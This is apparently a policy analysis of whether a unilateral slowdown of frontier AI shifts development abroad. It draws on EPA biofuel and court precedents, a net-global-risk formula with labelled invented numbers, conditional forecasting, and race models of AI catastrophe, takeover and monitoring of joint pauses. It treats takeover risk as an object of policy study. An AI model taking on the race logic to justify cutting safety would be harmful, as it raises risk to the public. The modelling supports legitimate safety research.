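The EPA used one economic model for American farming and another for the rest of the world. It then used satellite images to estimate what kinds of land foreign farmers would clear. In its draft of May 2009, the EPA estimated that ethanol from a typical new plant powered by natural gas caused 5% more emissions than gasoline over 30 years. In the final rule of 2010, it estimated that the ethanol caused 21% less, with a plausible range of 7% to 32% less.

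By then the EPA had better satellite data, and it had raised its estimate of how much higher prices improve crop yields. The change put corn ethanol just past the 20% threshold. Critics could reasonably be suspicious of such a large and convenient change, but the EPA had published its assumptions, so they could check them.

Later research has not settled the matter. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that corn ethanol produced under the programme probably causes at least 24% more emissions than gasoline, largely because of land use within the United States. So even an agency with good data on crops, prices and forests can be wrong about whether a fuel raises or lowers emissions. An estimate for AI would be even less certain. But the EPA could not have avoided the uncertainty by leaving out foreign land, because that would have meant assuming that no foreign farmer responds to the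 price of corn.

Congress explicitly ordered the EPA to count indirect emissions, but no federal law orders an agency to do the same for AI.

### "Someone else will do it" in court

Private parties can't sue an agency simply for ignoring Circular A-4. But federal courts can overturn a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary, and they have done so when an agency overlooked a risk that its own rule could create. In 1991 an appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had not properly considered the dangers of substitute materials. The following year another court sent back a fuel economy decision because the highway safety agency had avoided the question of whether its standard led to smaller, more dangerous cars. The agency later gave a fuller explanation, and the court upheld the standard.

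Courts have also examined the claim that stopping an activity in one place achieves nothing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA argued that limiting emissions from American cars would do little about climate change because emissions in China and India were growing. The Supreme Court replied that a domestic cut would still slow the rise in global emissions. The EPA's argument was not about leakage, because emissions abroad were growing regardless of American limits.

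The two clearest cases on substitution concern fossil fuels. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the bureau had offered four leases on land holding about two billion tons of coal, to extend two Wyoming mines that supplied about a fifth of American coal. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to national emissions because power companies would get the same amount of coal elsewhere.

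The court rejected this assumption of perfect substitution because the bureau had no evidence for it and it contradicted basic economics. If such a large supply disappeared, coal would become more expensive and power companies would burn less of it. The court did not cancel the leases, but the bureau had to redo its analysis.

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) concerned Liberty, a planned oil project on an artificial island off Alaska. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management used a model of energy markets and found that emissions would be slightly higher without the project, because other countries, some with weaker environmental standards, would replace the oil. This argument closely resembles the leakage objection to slowing AI, including its premise that foreign producers are more dangerous.

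However, the ocean energy bureau had left foreign oil consumption out of its total. Without Liberty, the world oil price would be slightly higher and people abroad would use less oil. The bureau said it could not reliably estimate how much less. The court threw out the approval, ruling that the bureau had to make an estimate or explain much better why it couldn't.

The coal bureau assumed its answer, while the ocean energy bureau calculated one but left out a response that would have had the opposite effect. An agency regulating AI could repeat the ocean energy bureau's mistake by counting the customers that Chinese developers gain from an American slowdown but not the American models they can no longer copy.

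Both cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The Supreme Court narrowed this duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the government for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to.

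The Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to study separate projects it was not deciding on. It also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should reach, as long as the agencies' choices are reasonable. An agency today could probably defend not examining what happens to the coal or oil after it leaves the ground. It would have more trouble defending an unsupported claim that refusing a project changes nothing.

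*Seven County* also has little direct bearing on cost-benefit analysis, because it interprets an environmental law that would rarely be central to an AI rule. A court would more likely judge such a rule under the statute that authorised it and the general ban on arbitrary decisions. An agency that relied on "someone else will do it" should therefore expect to have to estimate how much others would do, or explain why nobody can. A court would be less likely to intervene if the agency declined to regulate AI at all, because judges defer much more to an agency's decision not to make a rule.

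### Has anyone tried this for an AI rule?

No official analysis of an AI rule appears to have estimated how much development the rule would shift abroad, or how much danger that would add. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of its proposed AI Act dealt mainly with high-risk uses, such as software for hiring. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment did not cover the rules that now matter most for frontier developers.

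In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. It estimated the time companies would spend on the reports. That was sensible for a reporting rule, which was unlikely to slow developers down, but the estimate is no guide to analyzing a rule meant to slow them down.

American export law comes closer, because its rules on "foreign availability" let the Commerce Department examine whether a country can get a controlled product from a non-American source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Officials need evidence about actual suppliers and cannot simply assert that someone else will sell the product. But the test gives a yes or no answer for one product at a time, so an analyst could not use it to estimate how much faster Chinese laboratories would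 go if American ones slowed down.

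## How is net global risk calculated?

An analyst calculates how much a domestic rule reduces global risk by subtracting the risk it adds abroad from the risk it removes at home. The calculation needs six numbers, and nobody has measured any of them well for AI. It is still worth doing because it gives the leakage rate at which a rule stops reducing global risk, and people can then debate whether the real rate is higher or lower.

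### From domestic progress to global risk

The calculation covers a fixed period, say the next three years, and uses equal units of AI progress, such as points on a capability index. Without the rule, domestic developers would make Q units of progress. The rule prevents D of them. If each unit adds h percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, preventing D units lowers the risk by hD percentage points.

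Many rules also make the remaining progress safer, for example by requiring tests or better security. If a rule lowers the risk of each remaining unit by s, it removes a further s(Q − D). Adding the two gives the gross domestic reduction:

gross domestic reduction = hD + s(Q − D)

The leakage rate L is the IPCC's carbon measure with AI progress in place of emissions, so the extra progress abroad is L × D. If each of those units adds a percentage points of risk, then:

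net global risk reduction = hD + s(Q − D) − L·a·D

For carbon dioxide, a equals h, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Without a safety term, the formula reduces to hD(1 − L). *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) forecast a leakage rate of around 70% for a Danish carbon tax, so global emissions would fall by only about 30% of the Danish cut.

When foreign production does more harm per unit, we have to multiply L by a. Economists already do this for industries with dirtier foreign competitors. According to *Measuring Leakage Risk*, the best subsidy for preventing leakage from an industry depends on both how easily trade shifts and how much foreign producers emit. An industry that shifts easily to clean foreign factories may need less protection than one that shifts slowly to very dirty ones.

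### The break-even leakage rate

A rule breaks even when the risk it adds abroad equals the risk it removes at home:

L·a·D = hD + s(Q − D)

Dividing both sides by aD gives the break-even leakage rate:

L* = h/a + s(Q − D)/(aD)

A pure slowdown makes nothing safer, so s is zero and break-even leakage is h/a, or 1 divided by the risk ratio. If foreign progress is twice as risky as domestic progress, a pure slowdown breaks even at 50% leakage. The ratio between China and America is roughly 0.7 to 3.2, so break-even leakage could be anywhere from 143% down to 31%.

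The size of a pure slowdown doesn't affect its break-even rate, because D cancels out. Halving the slowdown halves both the benefit at home and the harm abroad. If leakage is above that rate, a smaller slowdown would still raise net global risk, but by less.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without the rule, domestic developers would make 100 units of progress, and the rule prevents 10 of them. Each unit adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if it is made at home and 0.10 if it is made abroad. Domestic development would therefore add 5 percentage points of risk without the rule.

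| Rule | Leakage rate | Gross reduction | Risk added abroad | Net reduction | Break-even leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure slowdown | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Slowdown that also makes each remaining unit safer by 0.01 | 50% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 140% |
| Pure slowdown | −30% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 50% |

The pure slowdown removes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points of risk at home. At 50% leakage, foreign developers make 5 extra units and add 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points, so net global risk does not change.

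In the second row, each of the 90 remaining units becomes 0.01 points safer, which adds 0.9 points to the gross reduction. This rule would still reduce global risk by 0.4 points at 100% leakage, so even someone who is sure that China will do everything America gives up can't reject the rule for that reason alone.

In the last row, rivals make 3 fewer units of progress because they have less to copy. The slowdown then removes 0.3 points of risk abroad as well as 0.5 at home.

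### Why safety rules tolerate more leakage

Leakage grows with the progress a rule prevents, while the safety gain applies to all the progress that remains. A rule that slows developers very little can therefore survive an enormous leakage rate. Using the same invented numbers, with a safety gain of 0.01 per remaining unit:

| Units prevented, out of 100 | Gross reduction | Break-even leakage |
|---|---|---|
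| 2 | 1.08 | 540% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 140% |
| 30 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 50 | 3.0 | 60% |

A rule can show a net reduction in risk in the last column even if its slowdown does harm. At 50% leakage, the combined rule saves 0.9 points, but the safety measures alone would save 1.0 (0.01 points on each of 100 units). The slowdown adds risk because, once development is safer, each prevented unit removes only 0.04 points at home but still adds 0.05 abroad.

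An analyst should therefore also calculate the break-even rate for the slowdown alone, given the safety measures, which is (h − s)/a, or 40% in the example. The combined rule may still be better if developers can't achieve the safety gain without slowing down, as supporters of pacing usually believe.

### Putting the result into money

US agencies usually put a dollar value on a lower risk of death by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

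The analyst also needs to assume how many people a catastrophe would kill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about events that kill more than 10% of the people alive. If such an event killed 10% of Americans, or about 34 million people, a net reduction in risk of 0.9 percentage points would prevent 306,000 expected American deaths, a benefit worth about $4.3 trillion.

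This sum has to cover the cost of complying with the rule and the value of AI benefits that are delayed or lost. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, counts administration and lost output as the short-run costs of AI regulation, and counts products that are never made as the long-run cost. If compliance costs $100 billion, the rule passes the cost-benefit test as long as the delayed and lost benefits are worth less than $4.2 trillion. The pure slowdown at 50% leakage fails the test whatever it costs, because it doesn't reduce risk.

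Costs lower the break-even leakage rate. At this valuation, $1 trillion is worth about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If compliance and delay together cost $1 trillion, the break-even rate falls from 50% to 29% for the pure slowdown and from 140% to 119% for the rule with safety gains.

People disagree about how to value the delayed benefits. If AI helped doctors save 20,000 American lives a year, a one-year delay would cost $284 billion at the same value per life. But nobody knows how many lives AI will save, or whether a slower start would permanently reduce the benefits. The analyst can list these benefits separately and say how large they would have to be to reverse the result.

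Leakage also reduces the loss of AI's benefits. A medicine that a Chinese laboratory discovers with AI may treat American patients too. If the rule prevents 10 units of AI progress at home and causes 5 abroad, the world loses only 5. An analyst who counts the danger from the 5 units abroad but not their benefits is biased against the rule.

The value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals, so it may be too low for a disaster that also destroys governments and supply chains. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead estimates the share of consumption people should be willing to give up. In one scenario, a planner acting for everyone would give up 70% or more of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. The result depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. If they value this less than the scenario assumes, the planner would either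 give up almost all consumption or prefer that no one build the technology.

An agency might also refuse to put a monetary value on deaths. In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). Such an agency could still report the net change in risk next to the costs, but readers would have to decide whether the reduction was worth the money.

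### What to do about uncertainty

If L and a are uncertain, the expected added risk depends on the average of their product:

mean of (L × a) = mean of L × mean of a + covariance of L and a

The covariance is positive if L and a tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose leakage is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, and the risk of each foreign unit is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The averages are 50% and 0.10, the same as in the worked example. The result for the pure slowdown is now:

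| How L and a are related | Mean of L × a | Expected net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| High leakage comes with high risk | 0.075 | −0.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.050 | 0 |
| High leakage comes with low risk | 0.025 | 0.25 |

For leakage from America to China, leakage and risk probably rise together, because a small American lead makes it easier for customers to switch and for Chinese developers to reach the frontier first. Multiplying average leakage by average risk would then understate the danger. Across destinations, higher leakage could instead go with lower risk, if companies find it easiest to move to countries that are also careful, such as Britain.

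The average can also differ a lot from the typical case. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper, estimated carbon leakage for many combinations of country and industry. The median rate was around 3%, but the mean was 14%, because some industries leak far more than the rest. An analyst who used a typical leakage rate for AI could similarly miss a small chance of a very high rate.

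### Asking forecasters about leakage

Forecasters can estimate what would happen both with and without an American slowdown, even though only one of the two can be observed. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format for this on its online forecasting platform. A yes-or-no "parent" question sets the condition, and forecasters answer a "child" question twice, once assuming yes and once assuming no. Metaculus later allowed child questions with numerical answers, which are needed to estimate leakage.

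For AI, the parent could be whether the United States will adopt a binding limit on frontier development by the end of 2027. Two children could ask for the best American and the best Chinese score on a capability index at the end of 2028. Suppose the average forecasts were:

| | If the US adopts a limit | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 180 | 190 |
| Best Chinese model | 178 | 176 |

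In this example, which is also invented, America loses 10 points because of the limit and China gains 2, so the leakage rate is 20%. Such an estimate would already include every route, such as customers switching to rivals and rivals having fewer methods to copy.

To capture the covariance, the organisers should also ask each forecaster how risky the extra foreign progress would be, multiply that person's two answers, and then average the products. Suppose one forecaster expects no leakage and a risk of 0.05 per unit, while another expects 100% leakage and a risk of 0.15. The average of their products is 0.075, whereas averaging L and a separately and then multiplying gives 0.05.

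Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but this doesn't always distort the estimate. If they put every score 10 points too low, the differences between the branches don't change. If they expect only half the true effect in both countries, the ratio doesn't change either. The estimate goes wrong if they misjudge one country more than the other.

A more serious problem is that a conditional forecast may not measure what the slowdown causes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight, explains that the chance of A when you observe B can differ from the chance of A when you bring B about. For example, an American slowdown is more likely after a terrible AI accident, and the same accident might frighten the Chinese government into slowing down too. Forecasters would then correctly predict less Chinese progress if America slows down, and the analyst would wrongly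 conclude that the American slowdown caused it.

One remedy is to add more conditions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI forecasters could work through every combination of ten yes-or-no variables, or 1,024 branches. For leakage, the variables could include whether an accident has happened, whether export controls are still in force and whether China has agreed to slow down. The analyst would compare branches that differ only in whether the American rule is in place. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has tested how well it works.

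AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Alexander. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did much worse on conditional questions. The Institute is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload an earlier save, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition occurs, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that nobody can observe whether the other forecast was correct. The paper also considers forecasts that influence whether their condition occurs. For example, a forecast of high leakage under a slowdown might persuade Congress to reject the slowdown, which would make the forecast impossible to check.

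### Has anyone asked?

No forecasting organisation appears to have published a paired question on AI leakage. The closest is a Metaculus pair on when AI systems will be able to develop AI software. Twelve forecasters predicted July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and April 2027 if it didn't. The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast.

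Those two forecasts are indirect evidence about leakage. If the forecasters had believed in perfect substitution, they should have given about the same date in both cases, because somebody else would have done the work on time. Instead, they expected a delay of 15 months. But there were only twelve forecasters, and they may have thought a restriction more likely in a world where AI was progressing slowly anyway.

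In 2023, a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute produced forecasts on a related question, how hardware policies would affect the number of frontier AI developers in 2030. The forecast chance of there being more than ten was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and a count of developers doesn't show where they are or how fast they are advancing.

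The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The median expert put it at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These scenarios concern AI progress in general rather than an American rule, so the forecasts can't provide L. They could help estimate h and a, but dividing the 4-point difference between countries would require further assumptions.

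Other surveys and markets ask about only part of the problem:

- Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, asked which events would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. They report answers on wars, treaties and accidents, but none on a domestic slowdown.
- *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?*, a market on the site Manifold, covered relocation in 2025. Traders put a 75% chance on nothing happening, but a move to Oregon would have counted as leaving.
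- Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's capability index by March 2027. This could become half of a leakage pair if forecasters answered it with and without an American limit.

Metaculus also has a question on how many months ahead America will be in AI on 1 January 2027, and the forecasts are around two months on each of three measures. This question would make a poor child question by itself, because losing a lead is different from leakage.

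### Common errors

Each of these mistakes changes the result for the pure slowdown in the worked example:

| Error | Correct leakage rate | Rate used | Correct net reduction | Reported net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring leakage | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assuming perfect substitution | 50% | 100% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Counting leakage twice | 50% | 100% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Treating negative leakage as zero | −30% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

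If substitution is perfect and Chinese development is more dangerous, a pure slowdown would make the world less safe. That is a stronger claim than saying a slowdown would achieve nothing, and it needs evidence for both assumptions.

Leakage can reach 100%. *Overlapping Climate Policies* gives the example of a Dutch carbon price that cuts emissions from Dutch power stations by a tonne. If the country then imports electricity whose production emits a tonne, total emissions do not fall. This can happen quickly because the Netherlands shares a power grid with its neighbours. An analyst who claims 100% leakage for AI needs to show where the foreign chips, customers and researchers would come from.

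Leakage is easy to double-count because its routes overlap. Suppose a customer leaves an American company for a Chinese one, which spends the money on chips and trains a better model. An analyst who adds up the lost revenue, the chips and the better model has counted the same leakage three times. It is safer to estimate the final change in foreign progress and use the routes only to explain it. A forecast of global risk under a domestic rule already includes leakage, so subtracting leakage from that forecast would count it twice.

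Analysts can easily miss negative leakage if they look only for companies that leave or rivals that gain. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that climate laws had increased carbon leakage over two decades, and thought the long-run rate in rich countries might be negative. They also found that recent laws cut emissions from production more than emissions from consumption, while older laws cut emissions from consumption more. A study that covered only the first three years could therefore have given a different impression of leakage.

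### What a linear formula misses

The formula treats each unit of progress in a country as equally dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, however, three-quarters of the risk from AI development at full speed falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period. On that model's assumptions, the last step of progress is nine times as dangerous as the first. Preventing ten units of progress could therefore reduce risk very little early on and a great deal later. Some of the risk in the model also accumulates each month that a capable system exists, even if nobody improves it, so slowing down adds some risk that the formula leaves out.

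Thresholds are harder to handle. If nearly all the danger comes from reaching one level of capability, 5 extra units add little risk when China would otherwise finish 20 units below that level, but a lot when it would otherwise finish 4 units below, because they take it past the threshold. The formula adds 0.5 points of risk in both cases.

The formula also counts only the extra foreign progress, although a rule may change how dangerous all foreign progress is. Suppose China would make 80 units anyway. If it copied American safety standards and the risk of each unit fell by 0.01 points, global risk would fall by another 0.8 points. If an American slowdown instead led Chinese developers to take less care over safety, and the risk of each unit rose by 0.01 points, global risk would rise by 0.8 points. Either change would be larger than the pure slowdown's effect on risk at home.

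Delay also changes the result. Suppose American developers make the 10 missing units a year later, when safety research has cut the risk of each from 0.05 to 0.04 points. The slowdown then reduces American risk by 0.1 points instead of 0.5. If Chinese developers make 5 units a year early, at a risk of 0.10 points each instead of 0.09, they add 0.05 points instead of 0.5. The slowdown now reduces global risk by 0.05 points, and its break-even leakage rate is 100% rather than 50%. The result in this case depends on how quickly each country's development becomes safer.

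Calendar time is also a poor measure of D when the speed of progress changes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a complete six-week stop would prevent as much progress as a twelve-week stop used to. An analyst who used the old pace would underestimate both the benefit at home and the amount of work that could leak abroad.

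## What do formal models say about slowing alone?

The formula for net global risk takes the leakage rate as an input. Economists and game theorists have built models in which the rival's progress, or how careful it is about safety, depends on what the leader does. Results differ on whether a country makes the world safer by slowing down alone, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what causes a catastrophe and how the rival responds.

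### Early race models

Much later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a successful AI is worth 1 to its builder. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

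If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

The model does not include a domestic safety law, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law raises the leader's safety level to 0.8. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.5. It prefers this to losing, which would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises to about 50%. If the law requires complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. The leader loses the race in both cases. Because the follower cuts its precautions only as far as it must to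 win, a moderate rule is worse than no rule in this example, but a very strict one is better.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part:

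chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a country has about a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, and 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country gains more by cutting precautions. In a race that depends mostly on luck, a country that slows down for safety only slightly reduces its chance of winning.

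Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In other races, public knowledge reduces the danger on balance, because countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the United States rushed to catch up. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A government that overestimates Chinese AI could likewise reject a slowdown even though its lead is large enough to allow one.

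Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's precautions matter too, both countries take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but only part of the safety depends on them. When countries don't know their own capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both countries are equally responsible for safety, each chooses at most 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, unless that level is already the maximum.

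The effect of narrowing the gap can also depend on hostility. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A slowdown that lets it catch up would remove that restraint. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high, so narrowing it could help.

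### A follower that learns from the leader

Unlike these race models, *Agreements Have a Clock* lets the follower learn from the leader. In it, the economist Li Gan simulates two countries month by month through a "takeoff period". Gan explains in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that this period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed the period lasts 18 months.

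In the model, the follower's own research and diffusion add up as follows:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's main case. If the leader stops, the follower learns less each month as it gets closer. With own research at a constant speed, the time it needs is:

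time to catch a halted leader = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and advances 1 unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 13.3%, and u is 4. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, although it was 6 months behind. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need 6 months.

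Gan's main case adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. The follower again starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan calculated the 81% rather than measuring it, by taking the gap and the catch-up time from ranges proposed by Lifland and colleagues and working out how much diffusion would produce both. In the simpler version with constant speeds, an eight-month gap would imply 58%, and a four-month gap 94%.

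The equation also rules out positive leakage while the follower is behind. It leaves out the customers, chips and researchers that a slowdown could send abroad, so a rule never speeds up the follower. In the example, the leader gives up 12 units in a year while the follower makes 6 units instead of 12, a leakage rate of −50%. The rate is negative because of what Gan left out, so it isn't evidence that real leakage is negative. For leakage to be positive by the time the follower caught up, new customers and inputs would have to increase the follower's speed by more than about 45% of its normal level.

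### Why a risk ceiling can backfire

In Gan's simulation, some domestic rules raise global risk even though the follower doesn't speed up. Either country can cause a catastrophe, by having a capable model or by training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, but the follower learns safety half as fast as the leader does at normal effort. In the main version, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the takeoff period, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone.

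The table shows the simulated chance of a catastrophe when the follower races at full speed. Because of rounding, the two countries' contributions don't always add up exactly.

| Rule for the leader | From leader | From follower | Global | Global if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
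| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| 2.5% for research, 5% for safety | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% for research, 5% for safety | 13% | 59% | 72% | 72% |
| Normal research, 25% for safety | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| Lag on using new models for research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
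| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

Under the risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep its monthly chance of a catastrophe below a limit. Without a follower, this would cut the risk from 75% to 65%. A lag, which makes the leader do its research with models from some months earlier, would cut it to 68%. But when a follower is racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

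Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. Without a rule, the leader finishes first and ends the danger before the follower has gone through this dangerous stage. A late slowdown gives the follower time to go through it too, with weaker safety knowledge. Measuring only the leakage rate would miss this, because until the date when the leader would have finished without a rule, the follower is no further along than it would have been anyway.

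The rules that fix shares of compute, which Gan calls compute floors, spread the delay over the whole period. Under the square-root rule that Parrack also uses, a leader that cuts research from its normal 50% of compute to 5% slows its research to about 32% of normal speed, for the same model and the same total compute. Much of the delay comes while models are still less capable, and safety research has more time to build up before the most dangerous stretch. The follower's contribution to global risk still rises from 13% to 31%, but the leader's falls so far that the total roughly halves.

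A leader that slows even more does worse. At 0.85%, the smallest share at which it stays ahead, its takeoff period lasts 47 months and the follower causes nearly all the remaining risk.

The leader's use of the time matters as much as the delay. A 12-month pause cuts global risk to 29% if the leader moves its research compute to safety. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, the risk is 71% and the follower overtakes it. Even the better pause leaves no margin for error, because the follower draws level just as the leader restarts.

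The leader could pause for longer if the follower learned less from it. Halving diffusion would allow a pause of about 15 months, which would cut the risk to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would allow a pause of 13.5 months, which would cut the risk to 24%.

### How realistic are the inputs?

Gan presents these figures as an illustration. The 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development in the leading country comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It is far above the 5% that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave for rapid progress. Gan also assumes that most of the danger comes late. If more of the danger came early, a ceiling would do less harm.

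The follower's own research looks too weak to represent China. For the same model at the same date, it runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, as if the follower had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack's estimates for a leading Chinese laboratory imply about 29% of the compute and 53% of the speed.

Gan also tried stronger followers, keeping the gap at six months. A follower whose own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed catches a halted leader in 7.6 months, and one at 71% catches it in six. China, at Parrack's 53%, would therefore need six to eight months rather than 12. To stay ahead of such a follower indefinitely, the leader would have to keep about 14% of its compute in research (0.5 × 0.53²), rather than Gan's 0.86%. Under the 5% rule, one of the best in the table, this follower would eventually overtake the leader unless the leader finished first.

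A slower takeoff makes a pause less effective. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, global risk is 87% in a race and 49% with the best pause by the leader alone, which starts almost 15 months into the period.

### A joint pause

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but Gan finds that the agreement may become harder to keep over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed research would advance faster. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheated two years later would need only 5.7. Detecting the cheating in time therefore takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than cooperation is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and each can check the other's, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, and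 if monitoring costs half as much, 31.8 months. These durations depend on made-up values for winning, surviving and monitoring. A 12-month joint pause reduces the simulated risk to 27%, barely below the 29% for the leader pausing alone, but a joint pause can last longer without changing who is ahead. A 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger.

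### How much would current proposals delay AI?

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports simulations of this waiting period and of Anthropic's own voluntary steps. The simulation figures are all medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Simulated delay |
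|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| One six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that the waiting period covers every small improvement to a model. The rule would delay the use of new models for research, and a rule of this kind raised global risk in Gan's simulation. Lifland's results measure how long a rule delays AI, not what happens to global risk in the meantime, so they don't contradict Gan's.

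The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its research. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the resulting delay. The 2–3 days measure only the progress prevented at home, so they are not a leakage rate. An analyst who entered six weeks as the prevented progress would overstate it by a factor of 14 to 21, and so overstate both the domestic benefit and any leakage.

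Even the larger delays may be too short for the necessary safety research. Larsen and Dean think the extra year from their 15% cap on compute for improving models would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

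### When would a country slow down out of self-interest?

Gan's simulated follower races whatever the leader does. Two other papers from 2026 ask when a rival would choose to slow down.

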